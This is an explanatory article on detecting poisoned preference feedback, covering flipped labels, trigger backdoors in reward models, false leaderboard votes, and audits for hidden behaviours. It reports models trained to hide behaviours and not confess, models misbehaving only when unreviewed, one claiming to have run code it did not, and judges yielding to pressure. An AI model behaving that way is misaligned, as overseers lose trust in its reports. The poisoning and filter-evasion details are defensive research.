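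Companies can also influence a leaderboard without casting false votes. According to Lambert, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by the research group Cohere Labs, studies how AI companies may have exploited LMArena's lack of transparency to raise their scores. LMArena has responded to the paper.

False votes on a leaderboard could also reach an assistant's training data. Developers train reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, which supplied one of the datasets in Shen and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels. A campaign of false votes for one model could therefore raise its rank and teach other models to imitate its style.

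### Whether anyone has tampered with an assistant's votes

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately corrupting a deployed assistant through user votes. Hillel and colleagues used open models and constructed the votes themselves. They contacted major AI companies about the weakness but could not test any safeguards those companies may have.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to votes, establish that the voters acted on purpose, and publish what it found. OpenAI took months to trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward it had designed itself. Votes from many accounts on a narrow subject would probably be harder to trace.

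Public campaigns to poison AI models usually target the website text that companies collect for pre-training. Organisers publish false or garbled material and hope it ends up in a training set. These campaigns are closer to the experiments of Alber and colleagues with medical articles and of Souly and colleagues with trigger phrases. Even a successful campaign would not show that anyone had corrupted an assistant through its feedback button.

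## Evaluations that respond where the average does not

A benchmark average discards most of the information from a test run, including the margin for every pair and the verdict on every item. A team can learn more if it can retrain the model, write its own prompts or inspect the model's internal activity. Each of these checks catches some kinds of corrupted feedback and misses others.

### Reward margins and calibration

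Random flips shrink a reward model's margins before they lower its accuracy much, and measuring the margins takes no extra computation because the model already produces them when it ranks a pair. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the clean reward model was both confident and correct on 39% of the test pairs. At a flip rate of 50%, that share was almost zero, but the share of confident wrong rankings had not grown, so the model had lost confidence throughout rather than learned the opposite preferences.

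Raw scores are a poor substitute for margins. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Part of that spread may be meaningless, because only differences between scores matter. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing those differences.

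A small average margin can also result from causes other than poisoning, such as harder test pairs, a shorter training run or softened training labels. Shen and colleagues found that some datasets produce more confident reward models than others, even with equal numbers of labels and no added flips. A fair comparison therefore needs two reward models built from the same language model, trained on the same number of labels for the same length of time, and tested on the same pairs.

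Even then, margins mainly reveal scattered errors. They may not shrink at all if an attacker consistently favours a brand or uses a rare trigger.

Calibration is more misleading, because it can improve as the labels get worse. A reward model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups test pairs by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual win rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

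Flipped labels can improve a reward model's calibration by making an overconfident model less confident. Suppose a model gives its preferred answers a 90% chance of winning and is right 75% of the time, a gap of 15 points. If flips lower its predictions to 70% and its accuracy to 68%, the gap shrinks to 2 points, although the model now ranks answers worse. In the extreme case, a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has no calibration error, but its predictions can't be used to rank answers. Better calibration therefore doesn't show that a batch of feedback is clean, and if margins have also shrunk, it is a reason to look for flips.

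### Comparing verdicts with a clean reference model

With a clean reference model, a team can count the individual pairs on which the two models disagree. McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes, is essentially the paired comparison from earlier, with counts instead of shares. If b is the number of pairs that only the clean model gets right and c the number that only the suspect model gets right, the difference in standard errors is

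$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

In Wu's experiment, flipping 10% of the training labels changed the verdict on 11.3% of the 8,552 test pairs, or about 966. The net loss was 0.9 points, or 77 pairs, which gives a z of 77/√966, or 2.5. This is slightly above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the true value is 2.5, chance variation in the test items would put the measured value below the threshold about three times in ten.

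Wu ran the test on 25 pairings of a clean and a corrupted model. It detected a flip rate of 10% in 64% of them and a rate of 20% or more in all of them. A different test compared five clean models with five corrupted ones as groups and detected every flip rate, including 10%.

Ordinary retraining may also produce a significant result, so a large number of changed verdicts is not suspicious in itself. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy within a set had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points, but two models from different pre-training runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

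The table shows how variation between seeds can affect McNemar's test, assuming 8,552 pairs and models that disagree on 11.3% of them. The first column is the standard deviation that the seed alone adds to a model's true accuracy. The third is the threshold a team would have to set for the drop in accuracy to keep false alarms at 5%. The last is the chance that the measured drop would exceed that threshold if flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

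| Seed effect, in points | False alarms between two clean models | Threshold for 5% false alarms, in points | Chance of catching 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1.1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 1.6 | 20% |

It is hard to know in advance which row applies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of image classifiers whose test accuracy differed by more than one point because of the seed. After long training, however, a network that did well on one half of the test set was hardly more likely to do well on the other half. Its advantage was luck with the test items, which McNemar's test already allows for. After short training, accuracy on the two halves was more strongly correlated, so some seeds had produced better networks. Reward models are often trained on their data only once, which is closer to short training.

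A team should therefore measure the seed effect by training several clean models and running the test on pairs of them. Wu does not report how often the test flags a pair of clean models, so some of the detections in the 64% rate may reflect differences that the flips did not cause. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments, retraining contributed about twice as much variance as the choice of test questions.

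A simpler method is to train several models of each kind and compare their average accuracies, using the spread between runs to measure error. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that this spread includes the variation from both the seed and the test items, provided that each run has its own test sample. If all runs share one test set, as they usually do, the conclusion holds only for that set. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points. A drop of 0.9 points is then 2.8 standard errors, which fits Wu's success with groups of five.

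More runs do not help detect poisoned labels if the test pairs do not cover what the attacker changed, such as the answers to prompts with a rare trigger.

### Retraining without one source of feedback

If an assistant develops an odd habit, a team can look for the cause by retraining it without one supplier's labels or one month of votes. Suppose the assistant names a certain painkiller in 30% of its answers about headaches. If the rate falls to 20% only when the team leaves out one supplier's labels, that supplier's data is the likely cause. The method works even if every label is correct, as in *Alignment Tampering*, because it measures how the data changes the model.

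Retraining the assistant with each supplier's labels left out in turn takes 35 training runs for six suppliers and five seeds per version, including five runs on the complete data. Retraining only the reward model takes much less compute, and in the trigger experiments the reward model learned the planted preference from about a tenth as many labels as the assistant needed.

A single run can point to the wrong supplier. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that one method of training language models on their own answers changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. Scoring all three runs on the same 175 problems did not remove the reversal. A team that had run only the first seed would have concluded that the method helped.

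Leaving out a supplier's labels also shrinks the training data and may remove whole subjects from it. To control for the amount of data, the team can compare this with removing the same number of randomly chosen labels from the full collection. If the model changes just as much, the supplier's labels had no special effect. If the supplier provided all the medical questions, the test needs a stricter control, such as replacing them with medical questions from elsewhere.

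Removing one data source at a time can fail to identify two poisoned sources. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned examples and two suppliers have each contributed 300. The backdoor remains after either supplier's data is removed, so neither supplier is identified. Training a separate model on each supplier's data would reveal both, but those models would be weaker and vary more between runs. Similarly, if a campaign of false votes lasted a year, removing any single month of data would not eliminate its effect.

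Some methods try to estimate the effect of removing data without retraining, which takes less compute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this kind of attribution as unsolved, because methods that need little enough compute to be practical tend to be less accurate. Their estimates can help in choosing which sources to leave out first, and retraining can then confirm or refute them.

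### Probes by topic, by user and with the batch's own prompts

Leaving out data helps only if the team knows which behaviour to measure. To find an unknown behaviour, the team can split its test results into many small groups. Suppose a test has 50 questions on each of 200 topics, or 10,000 in all, fewer than MMLU has. If accuracy on one topic falls from 90% to 40%, the overall average drops by only 0.25 points. But the drop on that topic is about six standard errors, more than the 3.7 needed for significance after a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests. This won't work if the attacker's target is narrower than the topics, such as one drug within a section on medicine.

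Most benchmarks contain no information about who is asking, so splitting results by user requires a different design. The therapy experiments of Williams and colleagues suggest giving the assistant matched prompts that differ only in how they describe the user. This needs no reference model, because the assistant's answers are compared with each other. A team can vary the user's age, politics, profession or location, or the date, and look for answers that change when they should not. But it cannot vary everything, and few testers would have thought to vary the user's favourite colour, which was enough to trigger the behaviour in one of those experiments.

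Williams and colleagues think public benchmarks missed their harmful models because the questions probably lacked the cues the models had learned to respond to. Prompts like those in the training data contain these cues, but usually only the developer has such prompts. An outside evaluator with a standard test suite is therefore at a disadvantage, however large the suite is.

The suspect batch is the best source of such prompts. If an attacker put a trigger in 0.5% of the batch's prompts, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them, and the chance of getting none is less than 1%. The average score over the sample will still barely move, so the team should run the prompts through the old and new models and read those whose answers differ most. With reward models, it can read the pairs whose margins changed most. Neither check will expose a behaviour that appears only on prompts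 unlike those in the batch.

Using a language model to read the answers saves time but can miss subtle harm, as the filter in the booking experiment did. Asking the assistant to explain itself is also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. When they confronted the model about treating users differently, it usually refused to continue or admitted to tailoring its answers. Such an admission is a useful lead, but the researchers already knew what to ask about.

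### Looking inside the model

A language model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts this list into a much longer one made mostly of zeros. Each nonzero entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. If a trigger activates its own features, an inspector might find the trigger by examining them, even when the reward model's scores look normal.

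*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) tests this idea on a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had trained with 10% poisoned examples. Adding the trigger to a prompt reversed 92.5% of the rankings that the model had originally got right. A small classifier was trained on the sparse features to tell pairs with the trigger from pairs without it, and it was right 92.7% of the time on Anthropic's harmlessness data. A classifier of the same design that used the raw activations was right 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

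The features also appear to cause the reversal. Suppressing the 200 features that the trigger activated most restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the reversed pairs, while suppressing 200 randomly chosen features restored it in 14.1%.

But the classifier was trained on examples that contained the trigger, and anyone who knows the trigger can find it with a text search. The paper leaves the detection of unknown triggers to future work, and its tests of other manipulations suggest that accuracy would drop. A classifier that recognised paraphrased answers with 94.6% accuracy managed only 72.5% when a different language model had written the paraphrases. False alarms would also far outnumber correct detections if the trigger were rare. If one pair in 1,000 contains the trigger and the classifier wrongly flags 7.3% of the clean pairs, it will flag about 73 clean pairs for every poisoned one.

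### Searching for a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor can find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. It used 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent had the right answer among its ten guesses in 35.5% of attempts.

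The most useful extra tool used another language model to write many varied plain-text openings, which the suspect model then continued outside the chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders added little, and a tool that altered the activations to try to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it did much worse on models trained on example conversations, especially those also trained with KTO not to confess. Poisoned preference labels are more like the conversations, since they show a behaviour without describing it, so an audit for poisoned feedback is probably closer to the harder cases.

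The success rates may also overstate how well the method works, because ten guesses is generous and every model in the set had something to find. The results do not show how often the agent would report a convincing but false suspicion about a clean model. However, a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might find more.

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues proposed another approach in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The auditor trains the suspect model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, but lets only a small share of its adjustable parameters change, typically 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily than one that does not.

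Kane and colleagues first tested limited training on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. None of ten prompting techniques distinguished these models from clean controls. Limited training distinguished all five from their controls, although the training examples did not contain the trigger. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When the team trained 5% of the parameters, the model showed 64% as much of this behaviour as it did after full training. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero.

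The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, but the guess doesn't have to be exact. In a test on seven of the AuditBench models, examples on a related theme were enough. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour fairly clearly, and they did not test the method in a realistic audit. A team with a suspect batch could start from the brands, people and causes that appear in it unusually often.

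### When no clean reference exists

A team without a clean reference model usually has a copy of the assistant from just before preference training, which the suspect feedback cannot have affected. The team can count how often names and habits appear in the answers of that copy and of the trained assistant. Good feedback also changes an assistant, so the comparison cannot be a pass-or-fail test, and people have to judge the changes it finds.

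A team can also train separate reward models on different parts of the feedback and compare them. It must split the feedback by supplier or time period, because a random split would put poisoned labels in every part. If models trained on different suppliers' labels disagree mostly about one company's products, the team knows to read the labels about those products first, although the disagreement does not show which supplier is at fault.

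Agreement among models trained on the same data is weak evidence that the data is sound. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in a group could share an error, such as giving a high score to a long answer that did not address the question, and that combining their scores did not remove the error.

Limited-parameter training can work without a clean model, because the auditor can compare how easily one model learns several behaviours. When Kane and colleagues tried all five behaviours on each of their five test models, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour more easily than the others. The exception was the model trained to leave tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard to teach to all five models.

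If the decision matters enough, the team can pay people it trusts for new labels and train a reference model on them. The data-size experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest that 16,000 to 40,000 labels would be enough for a dataset like HH-RLHF. For a fair comparison, the team should train the suspect reward model on an equally large random sample from the batch. But a sample contains fewer poisoned labels than the whole batch. If 0.5% of 160,000 labels carry a trigger, the batch contains 800 of them and a sample of 16,000 contains only about 80, fewer than the 212 that were enough to compromise a reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The team should therefore also compare the reference model with one trained on the whole batch, although some of the differences will come from the amount of data.

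## Checking the labels and the people who give them

The checks described so far all need a trained model. A team can also examine the labels directly before training. People found a well-known error in a public preference dataset this way, after a model trained on the data had already scored well.

### Bad answers with top scores

In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rather than people gave each answer a score and a written critique. *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports more than a million GPT-4 judgements on 250,000 conversations. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the answers by score, read the ones at the top, and found that many with a perfect 10 had scathing critiques.

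A bug in the UltraFeedback dataset gave a high score, usually 10, to answers that had earned the lowest score, 1 or less, as the Argilla developer dvsrepo reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023). dvsrepo read a few hundred of the answers scored 10 and found that most were useless according to their critiques. To find the rest, another developer had a language model rate the tone of each critique, then listed the roughly 1,800 answers that had a top score but a negative critique. This count is rough, because the model rated one critique as positive with 99% confidence even though the criticism was that the answer contained no output. Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, the description of a model it trained next, gives the number of faulty records as about 2,000, or 3% of the roughly 63,000 prompts.

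Zephyr-7B-beta, a popular open assistant, had been trained on the faulty scores with DPO. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, from the same starting model with the same recipe, and changed only the preference labels. Argilla chose the preferred answers using the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of GPT-4's overall score. This changed the preferred answer in about half of all cases.

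| Test | Zephyr, original labels | Notus, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (AI judge, out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MMLU | 61.07% | 63.03% |
| GSM8K | 12.74% | 15.16% |

Scores on the two chat benchmarks barely changed, although these benchmarks should most directly measure what preference labels change. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one point, which is larger than the difference between the models. The MMLU gain is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were included, but it could still come from the random seed, because each model was trained only once.

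The records that Argilla identified can explain at most about 6% of the changed labels, so this case does not show that benchmarks missed errors in half the labels. The rest changed because the new rule gives a different label to many pairs, and neither rule is obviously right. *Aligning to Illusions* overstates the size of the bug by attributing all of the changes to it. Nobody in this comparison trained a model on the old scores with only the 2,000 records corrected, so the harm done by the bug alone is unknown. Argilla also did not establish which rule would work better with the corrected scores.

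Reading the records worked here because the faulty ones were at one end of the scale and each came with a written reason that contradicted its score. A random sample of 100 prompts would have contained about three faulty records, which a reader could easily have attributed to GPT-4's occasional bad judgement. A preference label with no score or written reason gives a reader much less to check.

### Known questions and repeated labels

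When a labeler deliberately picks the worse answer, each record looks normal on its own, so a team has to compare many of them. The usual method is to mix in pairs where the team already knows which answer is better, for example because the other one contains a factual error.

Suppose 1,000 people label a batch and 50 of them reverse every choice. Each person also answers 40 questions with known answers. Honest labelers get 75% right, so those who reverse their choices get 25%. Each person's score has a standard error of 6.8 points, which makes the 50-point gap about seven standard errors. If the team investigates everyone with 20 or fewer right answers, it will catch practically all of the 50 and have about a 60% chance of investigating no honest labelers.

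The poisoning is hard to detect from averages over the same data. The workforce as a whole gets 72.5% of the known questions right instead of 75%. A reward model trained on the batch would probably lose less than a point of accuracy, since flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in Wu's experiment.

Now suppose the 50 people reverse their choices only on one topic, which makes up 1% of the prompts, and label everything else honestly. Two thirds of them will see no known question on that topic. Their expected score falls from 75% to 74.5%, a drop of less than a tenth of a standard error, so no threshold can separate them from their colleagues. Ten known questions on the topic would expose a typical offender, whose score would fall by 3.7 standard errors, but the team would have to guess the topic.

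How the pairs are distributed matters more against this kind of labeler. If the team assigns pairs at random, the 50 will supply only about 5% of the labels on the topic, and the honest labels will outweigh theirs. If people can pick their own tasks, the same 50 could supply most of those labels. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged conversations they held themselves, so a worker could steer towards any subject, and a user who votes can do the same.

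A team can also have a second person label some of the pairs. This covers the subjects in the batch and doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance. But the second person makes mistakes too. If honest labelers are right 75% of the time, two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, while a dishonest labeler agrees with an honest one on 37.5%. That gap is half as wide as with known questions, so matching 40 known questions takes 200 repeated labels per person. The method also fails if the second person belongs to the same group of attackers. Giving the same person the same pair twice finds careless people, but it misses someone who reverses every choice, because their answers are consistent.

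Teams often turn such comparisons into a rule for excluding people. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, a study in which experts compared crystals, dropped anyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time over at least 30 comparisons. The rule removed one expert. This cutoff is strict for so few comparisons, because after 30 of them an expert whose true agreement rate is 80% would have about a one in four chance of scoring below 75%. On chat data, where screened contractors agree on 63 to 73% of pairs, the rule would exclude most honest labelers.

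Users who vote do not answer test questions, so a developer can only limit how many votes from each account it uses for training. With a limit of ten, the 200 votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would have required 20 accounts. Such a limit makes a poisoning campaign more work but does not prevent it.

### Asking people to confirm their choices

If software flips labels after people have clicked, questions with known answers will reveal that something is wrong, but not whether the labelers or the software caused it. One possible remedy is to show labelers their recorded choices and let them object. Wu tested a similar approach in *Aligning to Illusions*.

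Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer labeled as their choice and a request for a written reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

Many participants defended in detail an answer they had not chosen. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then displayed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

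The 91% miss rate probably overstates how badly a confirmation page would work. Wu showed participants only one of the two answers and asked them for a reason, not a correction. Nine people who had not objected to any swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants noticed and said nothing. If a real confirmation page did no better, however, a batch with 10% of its labels flipped would still have 9.1% flipped after everyone had confirmed their choices.

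A better check is to present both answers again, in random order and without the earlier choice, and ask for a fresh judgement. The second judgement will still be noisy. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. At that rate, honest and dishonest labelers would differ in agreement by 12 percentage points, so a team would need nearly 900 repeated labels per person for this check to be as reliable as the 40 known questions.

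A team that uses an AI judge to verify labels should take the same precaution and hide the recorded label from it. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. The models could usually reread their own reasoning, but when Wu let them state only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked on nearly all the models. When Wu correctly stated each model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

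### Estimating the flip rate

A team can estimate how many labels are wrong without collecting new ones by training a reward model on four-fifths of the batch and using it to check the remaining fifth. If the model is 99% sure of its choice on a group of these pairs, and that confidence is justified, about 1% of the labels should contradict it. If 6% do, random flips of about 5% of the labels would explain the difference. The pairs must be new to the model, because it can memorise flipped labels it was trained on, which would make the estimate too low.

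*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* tested a refined version of the estimate on 2,714 pairs. The labels came from a formula, so the right answers were known. The researchers flipped a chosen share of the labels at random and ran the estimate. They also ranked the labels by how likely each was to have been flipped, and flagged as many as the estimated rate implied. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

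| True flip rate | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged labels that were flipped | Share of all flips that the method flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | | |
| 5% | 3.5% | 33% | 23% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 34% | 32% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38% | 53% |

The estimates rise with the true rate, though the last is almost 8 percentage points too high. The method is much less reliable for identifying which labels are wrong, because about two thirds of the labels it flagged were intact. The results also depend heavily on how the margins are calculated. With a cruder approximation, the same method estimated a flip rate of 21% in data without any flips and gave 193 intact labels a more than 95% probability of being wrong.

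On 3,504 real judgements by experts, the estimate was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. That interval is too wide to reveal an attack on 0.5% of the labels. If the attack used a trigger, it would probably go undetected in a larger batch too, because the reward model would learn the exception and correctly predict the flipped labels.

Wang and colleagues used the average margin from ten reward models to find doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, then had GPT-4 label some of the pairs independently. GPT-4's labels matched only 16.4% of the recorded labels among the 500 test pairs where the reward models contradicted the recorded label most strongly. The match rate was 54.4% where the average margin was close to zero and 95.6% where the models supported the recorded label most strongly. This is a good way to choose which labels people should recheck. However, GPT-4 is not an authority on what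 people prefer, and if all ten reward models have learned a planted rule, their average margin will support the poisoned labels.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular labels

Once a team has found an odd behaviour in the assistant, influence methods estimate which labels caused it. Let f measure the behaviour, for example the log-probability that the assistant names a certain painkiller when someone asks about a headache. Let L be the loss on one label and η the learning rate. A simple training step on that label moves the model's parameters by −η∇L, where ∇ denotes the gradient, a list of how strongly a quantity responds to each parameter. The step therefore changes f by about

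$$-\eta\,\nabla f \cdot \nabla L$$

A positive value means the label made the behaviour more likely. The team repeats the calculation at several points during training, adds up the results for each label, and reads the labels with the highest totals.

The method can trace a habit even to accurate labels, like those in *Alignment Tampering*, because it does not depend on whether a label is correct. It can also help check suppliers. Suppose one supplier provided 10% of the labels on headaches but 400 of the 1,000 most influential ones. We would expect about 100 by chance, with a standard error of 9.5, so the excess is obvious even if many individual estimates are wrong. The comparison must use the supplier's share of labels on the same subject, or a company that specialises in medical questions will always look suspicious.

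A model with 7 billion parameters has a gradient of 7 billion numbers for every label, which is too much to store for a whole batch. Pathmanathan and colleagues used gradients to choose which labels to poison, working with a small set of added parameters and compressing the gradients further. The compressed gradients worked as well as the full ones, but gradients predicted the effects of training only moderately well. Poisoning the labels ranked highest by gradient had more effect than poisoning random labels, but less than poisoning those with the largest margins.

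### Filters that look for unusual data

Anomaly filters detect training examples that differ from the rest and remove them before the final training run, so investigators can use them without suspecting a particular behaviour. Most of these filters come from research on images. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether they work on preference data in which 5% of the labels carried a trigger, which was enough to plant a strong backdoor.

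The poisoned preference labels did not stand apart from clean ones in the network's last layer, although poisoned pictures often do in image classifiers. Grouping the labels by gradient also failed. More than 2,000 labels were poisoned, but the only groups that were mostly poison contained between one and five labels. Removing the 10% of labels that the model fitted worst left most of the poison in place, because the model had already learned the trigger. This made the poisoned labels easy to fit, while honest mistakes remained hard.

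The opposite filter, which removes the labels that the model fits best, caught about 60% of the poisoned labels chosen for their strong effect but missed most of those chosen at random or by gradient. Catching 60% would still leave around 2% of the data poisoned, and in the tests on Llama 2, 0.5% was enough when the labels were well chosen and training was long. If this filter also removed a tenth of the data, about 70% of what it discarded was clean. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoning of instruction-tuning data can survive dataset filtering.

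Grouping disagreements by word may work better against a fixed trigger. The team has an AI judge label the whole batch without seeing the recorded labels, then calculates, for each word in the prompts, how often the judge agrees with the recorded labels on prompts containing it. Suppose the judge normally agrees with 62.5% of labels. If a trigger appears in 200 prompts and all their labels are flipped, agreement on those prompts falls to 37.5%, a drop of seven standard errors, which is significant even after correcting for testing 10,000 words. The method will also flag words from subjects on which the judge and the labelers honestly differ, so someone has to read the labels behind each flagged word.

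### Costs and false accusations

The table compares the checks for a batch of 100,000 labels from 100 people.

| Check | Extra work | A common reason for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records with extreme scores | A few hundred records | The reader's own taste |
| 40 known questions per person | 4,000 answers | The "known" answer is debatable |
| 200 comparisons per person with a second labeler | 10,000 labels, since each counts for two people | The person holds a minority view |
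| Estimating the flip rate | About five training runs of a reward model | The reward model is badly calibrated |
| Influence estimates | At least one gradient per label | The supplier specialises in the subject |

Checking labelers with questions whose answers are already known takes little extra labeling when a few people produce most of the labels. In Bai and colleagues' project, 800 answers would have covered the 20 or so crowdworkers who produced most of the data. But excluding one of them by mistake would have removed about 4% of the team's labels.

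Mistakes are likely when the known answers reflect a particular set of values. *Helpful or Safe?* reports a test in which three reward models rescored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose models matched the dataset's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained to judge safety matched only 45.2%. Suppose a team took its 40 known questions from these pairs, and a labeler who cared mainly about safety matched the labels as often as the safety scorer did. That labeler would have nearly an 80% chance of getting 20 or fewer right, a score that would lead the team to treat an honest person as a saboteur.

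*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* shows the same problem with a formula as the authority. Its crystal experts judged a feature of each material's electrons that a standard formula also scores. In the main dataset, 21% of their votes contradicted the formula, although the estimated rate of mistaken labels was only about 5%. When ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, at least 80% of the decisive votes went against the formula on six pairs. In simulations where the experts made errors but shared no standard of their own, the average was about 0.5 pairs. A team that had used the formula to set its questions with known answers would have marked these experts down for a judgement they shared. Excluding people can also change the overall result from the remaining labels, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters.

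Known questions with checkable answers, such as a sum or a bug in a program, reduce the risk of excluding honest labelers with unusual values, who should still get them right. A team can also have two other people relabel 100 of the suspect's pairs, without seeing the earlier choices, before it excludes anyone. Someone who reverses every label will disagree with them about arithmetic as often as about politics, while an honest dissenter will disagree mainly on one kind of question. A labeler who reverses labels on only one topic will show the same pattern as the dissenter, so the team has to read those labels and decide whether it wants the assistant to learn from them.
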